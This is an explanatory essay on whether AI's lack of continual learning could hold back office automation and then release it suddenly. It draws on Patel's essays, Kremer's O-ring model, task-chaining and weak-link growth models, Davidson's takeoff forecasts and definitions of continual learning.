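# Single missing abilities, such as continual learning, as a cause of sudden automation

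## The claim that one missing ability holds back many jobs

AI systems can do many of the tasks that make up office work, yet employers still hire people for most office jobs. One explanation is that the systems lack a single ability that nearly all of those jobs need. Such an ability is a *gating capability*, because an employer cannot hand a job over to AI that lacks it, however good the AI is at the rest of the job. The candidate that writers discuss most is *continual learning*, meaning lasting change in an AI system while it is in use, like the change in a new employee over the first months at a firm.

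If the explanation is right, AI could improve in other abilities for years while automating few jobs, and would then automate many in a short time once it gained the missing ability. This fast phase is called *discontinuous automation*, a rise in the share of jobs AI can do that is much faster than the earlier trend. The difference is one of degree, so the curve doesn't need to have a literal break.

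### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that start out random. In training, the developer's software compares the predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes the second stage, post-training, as the set of techniques that turn a next-token model into something useful for particular work. In this stage, developers fit the model to worked examples, shift it towards answers that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

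An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the work is finished or the agent stops without finishing. Information about the particular assignment is held in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Models do improve with what they read there. For example, after a model reads a few paragraphs in a firm's house style, its next draft is usually closer to that style. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement ends with the session unless something outside the model stores it.

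Developers have good reasons for keeping a model's weights fixed once it is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, focuses mostly on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a network's weights change to store something new. A network spreads its knowledge across the same weights, so storing a new fact disturbs old ones. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could also train a model to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually weaken its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds in the same article that safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps changing.

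Chatbots that seem to remember a user generally work from notes. The program around the model saves details of past conversations in a database and puts the relevant ones back into the context window. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. These notes still count as continual learning as defined above, because they last and affect later work, but much of the dispute is about how much a model can learn from them.

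### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as cleaning up the transcript of an interview. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for one employer, along with unwritten duties such as spotting that something has gone wrong or remembering what the boss disliked last time. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as video editor. Figures about automation are easy to misread because they switch between these units. An AI that does half the tasks in an occupation may eliminate no jobs if every worker is still needed for the other half, or many jobs if employers regroup the remaining tasks among fewer people.

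The gating argument is mostly about jobs, and its usual standard is the *drop-in remote worker*, an AI system to which an employer can give a remote job as if to a new employee, without redesigning the work around it. By dividing the work into tasks that suit the AI, a firm might get a great deal of value from a system that falls well short of this demanding standard.

### Patel's argument

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Patel argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of language models. He was answering people who blamed slow managers, and who held that the models of the day would transform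 the economy more than the internet had, even if all AI progress stopped.

Patel drew his evidence from producing his own podcast. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools in which models rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post, or wrote essays with him passage by passage. These tasks are short, self-contained, and involve only language, so they should suit a language model about as well as any task could. Patel scored the models at five out of ten, but their failure to improve troubled him more than the score. A human editor who starts at five notices small things, learns what the audience responds to, and gets better over the following months. A user can reword a model's instructions, but in his experience this produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people. He therefore kept paying a human to edit transcripts, although Anthropic's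 Claude 4 Opus could technically do the task.

Patel uses the saxophone to argue that better instructions are a poor substitute for practice. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When this student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. However good the notes became, they would never produce a saxophonist, because much of the skill can't be put into words. Patel says this is the only way users can teach a model.

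Patel anticipated some replies. Developers can train a model further with reinforcement learning, but somebody has to build a practice environment for each subtask, and his editors became very good without anyone doing that for them. Models also improve within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs. They became useful after he rewrote a passage himself and showed it to the model, but by the end of the session the model had lost that feel for his style. Summaries can preserve part of what a model picks up. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which condenses a long session into a summary, would often undo an optimisation that had been hard to achieve, because the summary left out the reason for it.

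Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him on the podcast that even then AI would automate white-collar tasks within about five years, because the work is so valuable and the training data is easy enough to collect. Patel expected that even with more data, models would do many subtasks tolerably but still be unable to work as employees. He predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solves continual learning, because software can pool experience in a way that people cannot. Thousands of copies could each learn a different job, and a single system could then combine what all of them had learned. By August 2026 Patel had qualified this, saying that merging many users' separate updates into one main model may be technically harder than updating each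 user's copy.

The 25% figure is a judgment, with no calculation to support it. Even as an upper limit it is large, since losing just a fifth of office jobs would be an enormous shock. The predicted jump is also in the *value of the models*, and it would lead to a jump in automated jobs only if employers could put that value to use quickly.

The podcast examples themselves are open to challenge. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with much of Patel's essay, commented that simple further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix these particular tasks, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy product. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought the co-writing problem was largely one of technique. If four paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, a file of well-chosen examples at the start of each session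 should also work. This argument is fair for style but weaker for knowledge that an editor could not easily put in a file, which the saxophone example was meant to illustrate.

After seventeen months of rapid progress, Patel still sees the gap. In November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". This is still one employer's report, but it fits the pattern the claim requires, in which AI's other abilities improve enormously and it still can't do the job.

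### Two other candidates

Continual learning has two main rivals for the role of gating capability.

One such ability is reliability on long tasks. An agent that can do each step of a project may still fail at the whole, because an error in any of the many steps can spoil the result. Patel gave the example of a small firm's tax return. An AI would have to collect receipts from different websites, chase missing invoices by email and file the form, work that would take a competent manager about a week.

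The other ability is *sample efficiency*, how much a learner improves per example, attempt or piece of feedback. In June 2026 Patel estimated that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He put the gap at close to a million-fold.

Continual learning, sample efficiency and reliability are harder to separate in practice than in theory. An employee who needs to be told something only once shows both continual learning and sample efficiency, and a worker who catches and remembers their own mistakes becomes more reliable by learning.

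### One claim, two forecasts

Patel opened his essay with the economist Rudiger Dornbusch's remark that things take longer to happen than people expect and then happen faster than they thought possible. Patel was "bearish" about transformative AI over the next few years and "especially bullish" about the decades after, and both views rest on the premise that AI can't yet learn a job. Until it can, better reasoning or coding lets AI do more tasks, but employers still need a person to tie those tasks together. An AI that gained the ability to learn a job would keep the earlier improvements. It would start with expert knowledge of law, accounting and programming, and would need to learn only local details, such as a particular client or filing system.

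The second forecast requires more assumptions than the first, chiefly that AI will already have the other abilities by then and that different jobs need about the same amount of the missing one. Someone could accept that the lack of continual learning holds back automation in many jobs today and still expect automation to proceed job by job once the ability improves. Patel expected plenty of warning rather than a single day of change, because companies have a strong incentive to release a partial version early. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

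Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He argues that AI research is full of results that a computer can check, and that current models are best at this kind of work. They could therefore automate AI research while still lacking the abilities that hold back other jobs, such as editing his videos, and the faster research would then supply those abilities.

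### The main positions

Others besides Patel see one decisive gap, though they don't all describe it the same way. In AI Engineer's *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), Yu Su of Ohio State University argues that agents can solve hard coding problems yet stumble over everyday digital work because general intelligence becomes dependable local expertise only through continual learning. Su also runs a company in this field, so he has a stake in that explanation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is closer to a problem of sample efficiency.

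Others think AI has many gaps and that all of them are narrowing. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt guessed that for most useful tasks, AI was held back by something other than an inability to learn on the job. Software agents in mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. His main objection was that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. He argued that AI was worse than people at judging its own work and at learning from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and AI was improving at both. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described a gradual path in which developers retrain a deployed model every week and later every day, adding more and more data from real jobs, until a better method replaces this makeshift one. According to Patel in *The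 next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the large AI companies are making a related bet by training models on millions of checkable tasks, in the hope that general problem-solving skill will make up for weak learning.

Gradual progress of this kind can still be quick. Kokotajlo expects the pace to rise sharply once AI automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that once AI can take over this research, it will soon lead to AI that can do all white-collar work. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects engineering to accelerate greatly, but without models that are "dramatically different in nature".

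A third group argues that institutions slow automation, because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to decide what to allow, and customers have to trust the result, all of which takes time however capable the models are. The usual precedents are electricity and the internet. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that both took decades to change how people live, while describing the opposing belief that superintelligence would transform the world almost at once. Mowshowitz made a related argument in his reply to Patel. He argued that models stuck at the level of 2025 would still transform the economy, even without the missing ability, because people would reorganise work around them and stop trying to fit them into "existing human-shaped holes".

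All three groups would have predicted the slow automation seen so far, so it does little to show which of them is right. They disagree about what a drop-in remote worker would change. Those who stress institutions expect slow organisations to delay its adoption, as they did with every earlier technology. Those who think one missing ability is decisive reply that adoption is slow because firms must reorganise to use present AI, and that a system able to learn a job as it stands would fit into the firm much as a new hire does.

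## How one bottleneck can turn gradual progress into a jump

When AI gains a missing ability, how suddenly jobs become automatable depends on how the tasks within a job combine and how much jobs differ in what they require. Economists modeled how tasks combine long before language models existed, and basic statistics is enough to work out the effect of differences between jobs.

### When an ability is gating

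A gating capability is one that AI must have before it can take over a job, but AI may also lack other things the job needs. *Readiness* is the state in which AI has every ability the job needs except the gating one. Adding the gating capability automates the job only in that state.

An accounts clerk at a building firm has learned that one supplier sends every invoice twice, and that the owner wants to see any bill from a certain site before the firm pays it. An AI system might read invoices perfectly and know the tax rules, but retain nothing from one week to the next. Better knowledge of tax law would not stop it from paying the supplier twice. If nothing else can substitute for this kind of learning, the clerk's job can't be automated without it.

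Many abilities are useful but not gating, because more of something else can make up for a shortage of them. Faster reading would make the AI clerk more valuable, for example, but a firm can make up for slow reading by running several copies at once.

High cost is a separate obstacle from a missing ability. If an AI had every ability the clerk's job requires but cost a million dollars a year, the firm would use it if the price fell far enough. Slow adoption is a third obstacle: the AI can do the job at a good price, but the firm has not yet given it access to the bank account, or the owner does not trust it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a forecasting study for the funder Open Philanthropy, accounts for both cost and slow adoption in its definition of tasks that AI can "readily" perform. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would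 profit from making the necessary changes to their work, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. If a firm takes ten years to make changes it could make in one, it is adopting slowly, and the delay is not evidence that the AI lacks an ability.

When an AI succeeds only some of the time, it is harder to say whether it lacks an ability or is just expensive to use. If it gets a task right once in twenty attempts, a firm can let it keep trying, provided a person can recognise the right attempt at a glance. The same success rate is useless if checking an attempt means redoing the work. A missing ability is therefore more likely to block automation where mistakes are hard to spot or undo.

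### Tasks whose qualities multiply

The standard model of how one weak task can spoil a whole piece of work comes from development economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the launch temperature made the O-rings malfunction. Kremer proposed that small differences in workers' skill could go with enormous differences in wages between countries because the effects of mistakes in different tasks multiply.

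In the model, a firm's product requires *n* tasks. The quality of task *i*, written *q*ᵢ, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after someone performs the task. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining the product, or it could mean work that always costs the product 5% of its value. Kremer's full formula also includes capital and the scale of the firm. Without them, output as a share of its maximum is

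*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant cannot make up for lacking a good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

Now take a job with ten tasks and an AI that is weak at the tenth.

| Quality of the other nine tasks | Output with the tenth at 0.2 | Output with the tenth at 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 each | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
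| 0.7 each | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The same improvement in the tenth task raises output about fivefold in both rows, but it adds about 23 times as much output in the top row as in the bottom one. The level of output matters more than the proportional increase because the employer is comparing the AI with a person. Suppose a person does each of the ten tasks at 0.98, for an output of 0.82. The AI in the top row overtakes this person once its tenth task reaches about 0.89, while the AI in the bottom row never does.

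To be ready, an AI must do the other tasks very well. If it scores 0.95 on nine tasks, even a perfect tenth would bring its output only to 0.63. To match the person, it would need to average about 0.98 on those nine. A cheap AI could win the job with somewhat lower quality, but where tasks really do multiply, a low price can make up for only a limited loss of output.

Because the task scores are multiplied, output rises in a straight line as the tenth task improves. The jump comes from the employer's choice, which switches from no to yes at a particular level. Before that level, an AI can improve a great deal without visible effect. If it improves from 0.7 to 0.99 on nine tasks while its tenth stays at 0.2, its output rises from 0.008 to 0.18. Tests of the nine tasks would show large gains, but the employer would still keep the person.

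In the model, a small improvement in one task raises output in proportion to the product of the qualities of all the others, which is 0.91 in the top row and 0.04 in the bottom row. In Kremer's labour market, firms whose workers are excellent at the first *n* − 1 tasks therefore bid the most for an excellent worker at the last. If AI developers face the same incentive, the reward for supplying a missing ability grows as AI gets better at everything else. This incentive should bring the ability sooner, and it supports Patel's expectation that partial versions would give some warning.

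### Leaving the last task to a person

The example so far assumes that the AI does the whole job or none of it. A real employer with an AI that does nine tasks at 0.99 would keep a person for the tenth rather than accept an output of 0.18. At the person's quality of 0.98, the combined output would be about 0.90, which is better than the person achieves alone and takes much less human time.

The labour economist David Autor applied Kremer's idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reproduces. He argued that when machines make some steps in a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks that machines do not do, and the quality of each task depends on the attention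 it gets. Automating one task therefore frees attention for the others and improves them, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because a better-run process makes the remaining human bottleneck worth more.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the mechanism to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy, but the firm will need fewer lawyers unless better and cheaper service attracts enough new clients to keep them all busy with that work. Gans adds that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker.

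If workers spend the whole day on the remaining 10%, employment holds up until AI can do the last task, and may then fall quickly. If the firm instead combines the leftovers of ten jobs into one, nine jobs disappear before AI gains the missing ability, and the decline is gradual. Combining jobs this way requires a last task that the firm can separate from the rest, such as client meetings. The firm can't separate out the accounts clerk's memory of its exceptions, because the clerk uses it in nearly every task. An ability needed throughout a job is therefore a much better candidate for a gating capability than one needed for only one task.

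Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation decisions come in lumps. Automating one task changes the return to automating another, so a firm may adopt a bundle of tools together even when the technology improves smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result by a different route. They treat work as a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can attempt it while a person checks the result. AI can also carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain, with a person checking only the end. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time for a chain is

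time for one check ÷ probability that every step in the chain succeeds

A longer chain saves checks but fails more often, so chains become worthwhile only when AI is reliable enough.

In their two-step example, AI quality improves smoothly, but the firm's use of AI jumps at two points. The hard step takes a person 6 units of time and the easy step takes 8. Checking an AI's attempt takes 3.5 units for the hard step and 4 for the easy one. AI quality, α, runs from 0 to 1, and the AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. Below α = 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step only. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps in one chain.

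At the upper threshold, the hard step switches from entirely human to entirely automated. The two arrangements cost the same at that point, so the switch itself saves nothing, but cost falls much faster afterwards. Under the formulas of Demirer and colleagues, the rise from 0.5 to 0.92 cuts the cost from 14 to about 10.3, and the shorter rise from 0.92 to 1 cuts it to 4. A sudden change would therefore appear in a firm's records of who does each step, while its accounts would show only that cost began to fall faster.

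The same model gives a reason to doubt that a weak ability is always a bottleneck. In another of its examples, AI succeeds at a hard step only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step more cheaply. The cheapest arrangement still gives the step to AI, because it falls between two steps at which AI succeeds 95% and 90% of the time. Having AI run all three as a chain costs 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whoever does it best alone. Kremer ruled this out by assuming that quantity could not replace quality. Demirer and colleagues allow it by assuming that a person can recognise a failure at the end and that repeated attempts require nothing except time for checking. Where both assumptions hold, a weak ability need not block automation of the job. The assumptions fit fixing a software bug with good tests much better than advising a client, where a failure may show up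 a year later.

The order of steps in a job also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two hard steps and two easy ones. The firm uses no AI when the two kinds alternate, but uses it for both easy steps when they are next to each other. In data on how people use Anthropic's models, they similarly find that AI does neighbouring steps more often than would happen by chance, and does less of the work where suitable steps are scattered. Some of this evidence depends on a language model's guesses about the order of tasks, but business processes that people documented give the same results. Jobs with the same tasks may therefore need different levels of AI capability before it is worth handing those tasks to AI.

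### Weak links across the economy

The economist Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to national output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a production function in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other:

*Y* = ( Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even with infinite amounts of every other task, total output would only equal the output of the one that remained limited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because estimates of how easily machines replace labour put an upper limit on it. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of US business income that pays for it has fallen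 from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if other, scarcer tasks limit how much abundant computing can add to output.

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by (1/(1−*s*)) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely good software would add about 2% if σ were 0.5, and less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all the mental work that people could do remotely at a third of output, and at σ = 0.3 its infinite automation would add only about 18%. Applying the same formula to larger shares shows how late the gains come:

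| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | Output relative to today, at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times |
| 100% | unlimited |

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. This resembles the gating argument in that early progress appears to do little and late progress does a lot. But a jump in automated jobs need not bring a jump in economic growth. A drop-in remote worker could make every remote job automatable within a year while nursing, building and other physical work still limited national output.

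These results depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, infinitely automating remote mental work would more than triple output instead of adding 18%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

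Jones and Tonetti find that when machines improve smoothly, a firm switches a task from people to machines just as their costs become equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gains come afterwards, as the machines keep improving. A gating capability breaks this pattern. While the AI clerk still can't learn on the job, its other skills keep improving and its price may keep falling. Once it can, it may be far better or cheaper than a person from its first day, and the firm then gets years of accumulated progress at once.

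### From one job to many

A jump in one job would hardly be noticeable in an economy with thousands of kinds of job. For automation across the economy to jump, AI has to take over many of them at about the same time. Suppose AI has every ability these jobs require except one, the gating capability, which is scored in points. Each job has a threshold, the score at which an employer can hand it over to AI. The *threshold spread* is how widely these thresholds vary.

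Suppose the capability starts at zero and rises 10 points a year, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 50. The standard deviation measures their spread, and about two-thirds of jobs have thresholds within one standard deviation of the average. The share of jobs AI can do then grows as follows.

| Year | Capability score | Share of jobs, standard deviation 2 | Share of jobs, standard deviation 20 |
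|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 40 | 0% | 31% |
| 4.5 | 45 | 1% | 40% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 5.5 | 55 | 99% | 60% |
| 6 | 60 | 100% | 69% |
| 8 | 80 | 100% | 93% |

The capability improves at the same pace in both cases. With the narrow spread, AI can do almost no jobs for more than four years, then almost all of them a year later. With the wide spread, the share of jobs AI can do rises throughout the decade, without a sudden jump in any one year.

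In a normal distribution, the middle 80% of cases covers 2.56 standard deviations, so the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of jobs is

2.56 × threshold spread ÷ yearly rise in the capability

This is about half a year if the standard deviation is 2 points and about five years if it is 20. The amount of warning also grows with the standard deviation. The rise from 1% to 10% of jobs takes two and a half months in the first case and two years in the second.

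Only the ratio of the thresholds' spread to the rate of progress matters, so a wide spread does not rule out a jump. If a new method raised the capability by 100 points a year and the jobs' thresholds had a standard deviation of 20 points, the share of jobs past their threshold would also go from 10% to 90% in half a year. The points are arbitrary, so a forecaster needs to know how far apart the thresholds are in years of progress.

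The ten-task job gives some reason to expect thresholds to vary widely. Its threshold for the tenth task was 0.89 when the AI did the other nine at 0.99. If the AI did them at 0.985, the threshold would be 0.94, and at 0.98 it would be 0.98. Small differences in how well the AI does the other tasks therefore spread the thresholds out, even among jobs that need the same kind of learning. Differences in how much harm a mistake does would spread them further. A podcast producer can tolerate an editor who forgets a preference once a month, but a hospital would need its pharmacist to forget allergies less often than that.

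### Models that assume a wide spread of difficulty

Davidson built the best-known forecast in which AI takes over tasks progressively. He estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He uses a general measure of progress, *effective compute*, rather than a single missing ability. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the training methods, and harder tasks need more of it. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, although he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his model, the remaining tasks become automatable progressively between those two levels.

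Like the threshold model, the calculation divides a distance by a speed. In a simple version where AI doesn't help with research, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude per year, so the four orders of magnitude take eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens this to about 12 years. When Davidson then lets AI speed up the research that improves AI, the time falls to about five years. He also runs the model many times with different assumptions. The median is about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

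Davidson's reasons for expecting a large gap apply equally to thresholds for a single ability. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he argues that AI is unusually strong compared with people at some tasks, especially where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check, or mistakes do little harm. AI could therefore automate the first 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. He notes that the main evidence for a small gap, such as the modest difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans, relies on a single scale of intelligence and doesn't account for this unevenness.

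Even with a wide spread, the transition could still be fast. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that it would take less than a year without any break in the trend, and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The speed in Davidson's model comes from rising investment and from AI improving AI, so no single ability has to be decisive. Rapid automation would therefore not by itself confirm the gating argument. Better evidence would be many dissimilar jobs becoming automatable soon after one particular ability improved, while AI's other abilities kept to their earlier trend.

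His model also leaves out the event Patel has in mind. Davidson assumes that developers reach full automation by scaling and refining existing approaches, without a fundamentally new kind of algorithm, and he says his framework ignores certain discontinuities. A breakthrough in continual learning that worked at modest scale would be one of these. His results show what to expect if no such breakthrough occurs or is needed, but they cannot show that one is unlikely.

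GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, is a more elaborate simulation of automation and economic growth, with more than forty parameters that users can change. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a staff member's attempt to automate parts of his own work, including building a replica of GATE's website. It points out that when AI takes over one task, the bottleneck moves to another that people may not have noticed, which is a problem for any forecast of this kind. If AI could write better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff, the hard part would become following up on a guest's answers during the recording. Anyone who reduces a job to one task and predicts when AI will do it will probably predict automation too early. An ability that looks like the last one missing may not be, because people tend to find the next obstacle only after AI has cleared the current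 one.

### The five premises of a jump

The models show that a single missing ability could cause a jump in automated jobs if five things were true:

1. Many jobs need the same missing ability.
2. AI is ready in those jobs, with every other ability they require.
3. Employers have no workaround, meaning a way to automate the jobs without the ability.
4. AI passes the jobs' thresholds in a short time.
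5. Employers adopt the new systems quickly.

The size of the jump depends on how many jobs share the need. If only 30% of jobs remain unautomated because AI can't learn, at most 30% can be automated once it can. The others will still require better robots, legal permission or something else. The term "continual learning" can also cover different needs. The accounts clerk has to remember facts about suppliers, a video editor has to develop taste, and a negotiator has to learn how a particular counterpart behaves. A method that supplied only the first kind of learning would automate only some of the jobs that seem to need continual learning.

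The jump shrinks in the same way if some of the jobs require other abilities that AI still lacks. Suppose AI has all the other abilities for 40% of jobs when it gains the missing one. Those 40% become automatable together, and each remaining job becomes automatable later, once its own last obstacle is removed. In the extreme case, AI has the other abilities for almost no jobs, and gaining the missing one produces something like the bottom row of the ten-task table, a large proportional gain that no employer would pay for. AI should gain more of the other abilities over time, so the jump would be larger if the missing ability arrived late than if it arrived early.

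A longer wait for the missing ability also gives developers and firms more time to find workarounds, which make the jump smaller by automating some jobs in advance. A developer might train a model on thousands of examples of a particular job, or a firm might reorganise the work so that it needs less learning. If such methods automated 5% of the original jobs each year, 40% would be automated after eight years, and the missing ability could then automate only the remaining 60%. Expensive workarounds reduce the jump less, because many employers won't pay to automate a job until the missing ability lowers the cost.

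Exceptions to these first three premises compound. If each premise held for 80% of jobs, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about half of jobs.

In the threshold model, the speed of the jump depends on the ratio between the spread of the thresholds and the ability's rate of progress. If the thresholds are widely spread or the ability improves slowly, automation rises gradually, though AI can eventually do just as many jobs. Patel's explanation of the present could still be correct in that case, but automation in the years after the ability began to improve would follow the pattern in the wide column of the table.

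Even if AI's abilities jump, slow adoption would make the effect on workers more gradual. Suppose employers take six years on average to hand over a job that AI can do, with a standard deviation of three years. If these delays are normally distributed and independent of the thresholds, going from 10% to 90% of jobs handed over takes 7.7 years with the narrow threshold spread and 9.2 years with the wide one. AI's abilities cover the same range in half a year in the narrow case and five years in the wide case, so slow adoption shrinks the difference from 4.5 years to 1.5. Davidson weakly expected slow adoption, with about ten years between AI being used in 20% of economic tasks and in more than 95%, provided that AI remained under human control. Adoption would be faster if drop-in remote workers fitted into firms as easily as their proponents expect.

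## Continual learning and the ways to build it

Chatbots that keep notes on their users already count as continual learners, so the claim that AI lacks continual learning can't mean that it has none. An editor who has spent six months learning what an audience likes has just learned far more than these chatbots have. A useful definition has to separate whether a system learns from how well it learns.

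### What counts as continual learning

Roughly speaking, a system either undergoes lasting changes in use or doesn't, but how well it learns is a matter of degree. That depends on how often it updates, how much useful knowledge or skill it gains from a given amount of experience, and how much of its earlier ability it keeps. People forget skills they don't practise, so a system could learn as well as a person without perfect retention.

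*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of linked professional assignments, expresses the idea as an update rule:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

*θ* stands for the model's weights and *s* for everything the system stores outside them, such as memories and saved procedures. The experience *e* includes the agent's actions, their results and any feedback. *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes, and *n* counts the updates. Suppose the AI that replaced the accounts clerk pays a supplier twice and the owner corrects it. The correction is part of *e*. The system might add a line about the supplier to its notes, which changes *s* but not *θ*, or the developer might train the model on the correction, which changes *θ*. Either change counts as continual learning if it lasts and helps with later work.

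*U* has a subscript because the learning procedure can itself change. An agent that rewrites its own instructions for taking notes will learn from its next assignment in a different way. *Continual Learning Exam* treats this as recursive self-improvement and distinguishes it from accumulating knowledge about a task, which can go on for years under a fixed procedure.

Some cases are harder to classify, such as a notes file that a person writes after reading through the agent's mistakes. The file lasts and the system still changes, but it learns inefficiently because each lesson requires a person's attention. The agent is a better learner if it notices its own failure and writes the note itself.

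A session of a million tokens is a borderline case of continual learning. At 40,000 tokens a day, a rough figure for how much a person reads or thinks, it would cover 25 days of work. That is long enough for the model to retain what it learns throughout a three-week assignment, but in a job that lasts for years, it would lose everything it had learned when the session ended.

Nightly retraining on the day's work also counts as continual learning, because the weights change while the system is in service. But then releasing a new model every few months, trained partly on what users did with the old one, is hard to exclude, since it differs only in frequency. A new employee who could absorb corrections only twice a year would be a very poor learner, but nobody could say exactly how frequent the learning must be to be good enough.

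*Continual Learning Exam* also ranks learners in five tiers by how much they can do without human direction. In the bottom tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when it updates. In the next tier, the agent makes these decisions itself within one family of tasks, and in the middle tier it can do so in unfamiliar domains without a person designing a procedure for each. In the top two tiers, the agent does research, designing its own investigations and eventually choosing its own problems. Agents such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have the abilities of the bottom tier and some from the next. A drop-in remote worker would probably have to reach the middle tier, because employers would give it jobs nobody had prepared it for.

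### Long contexts and compaction

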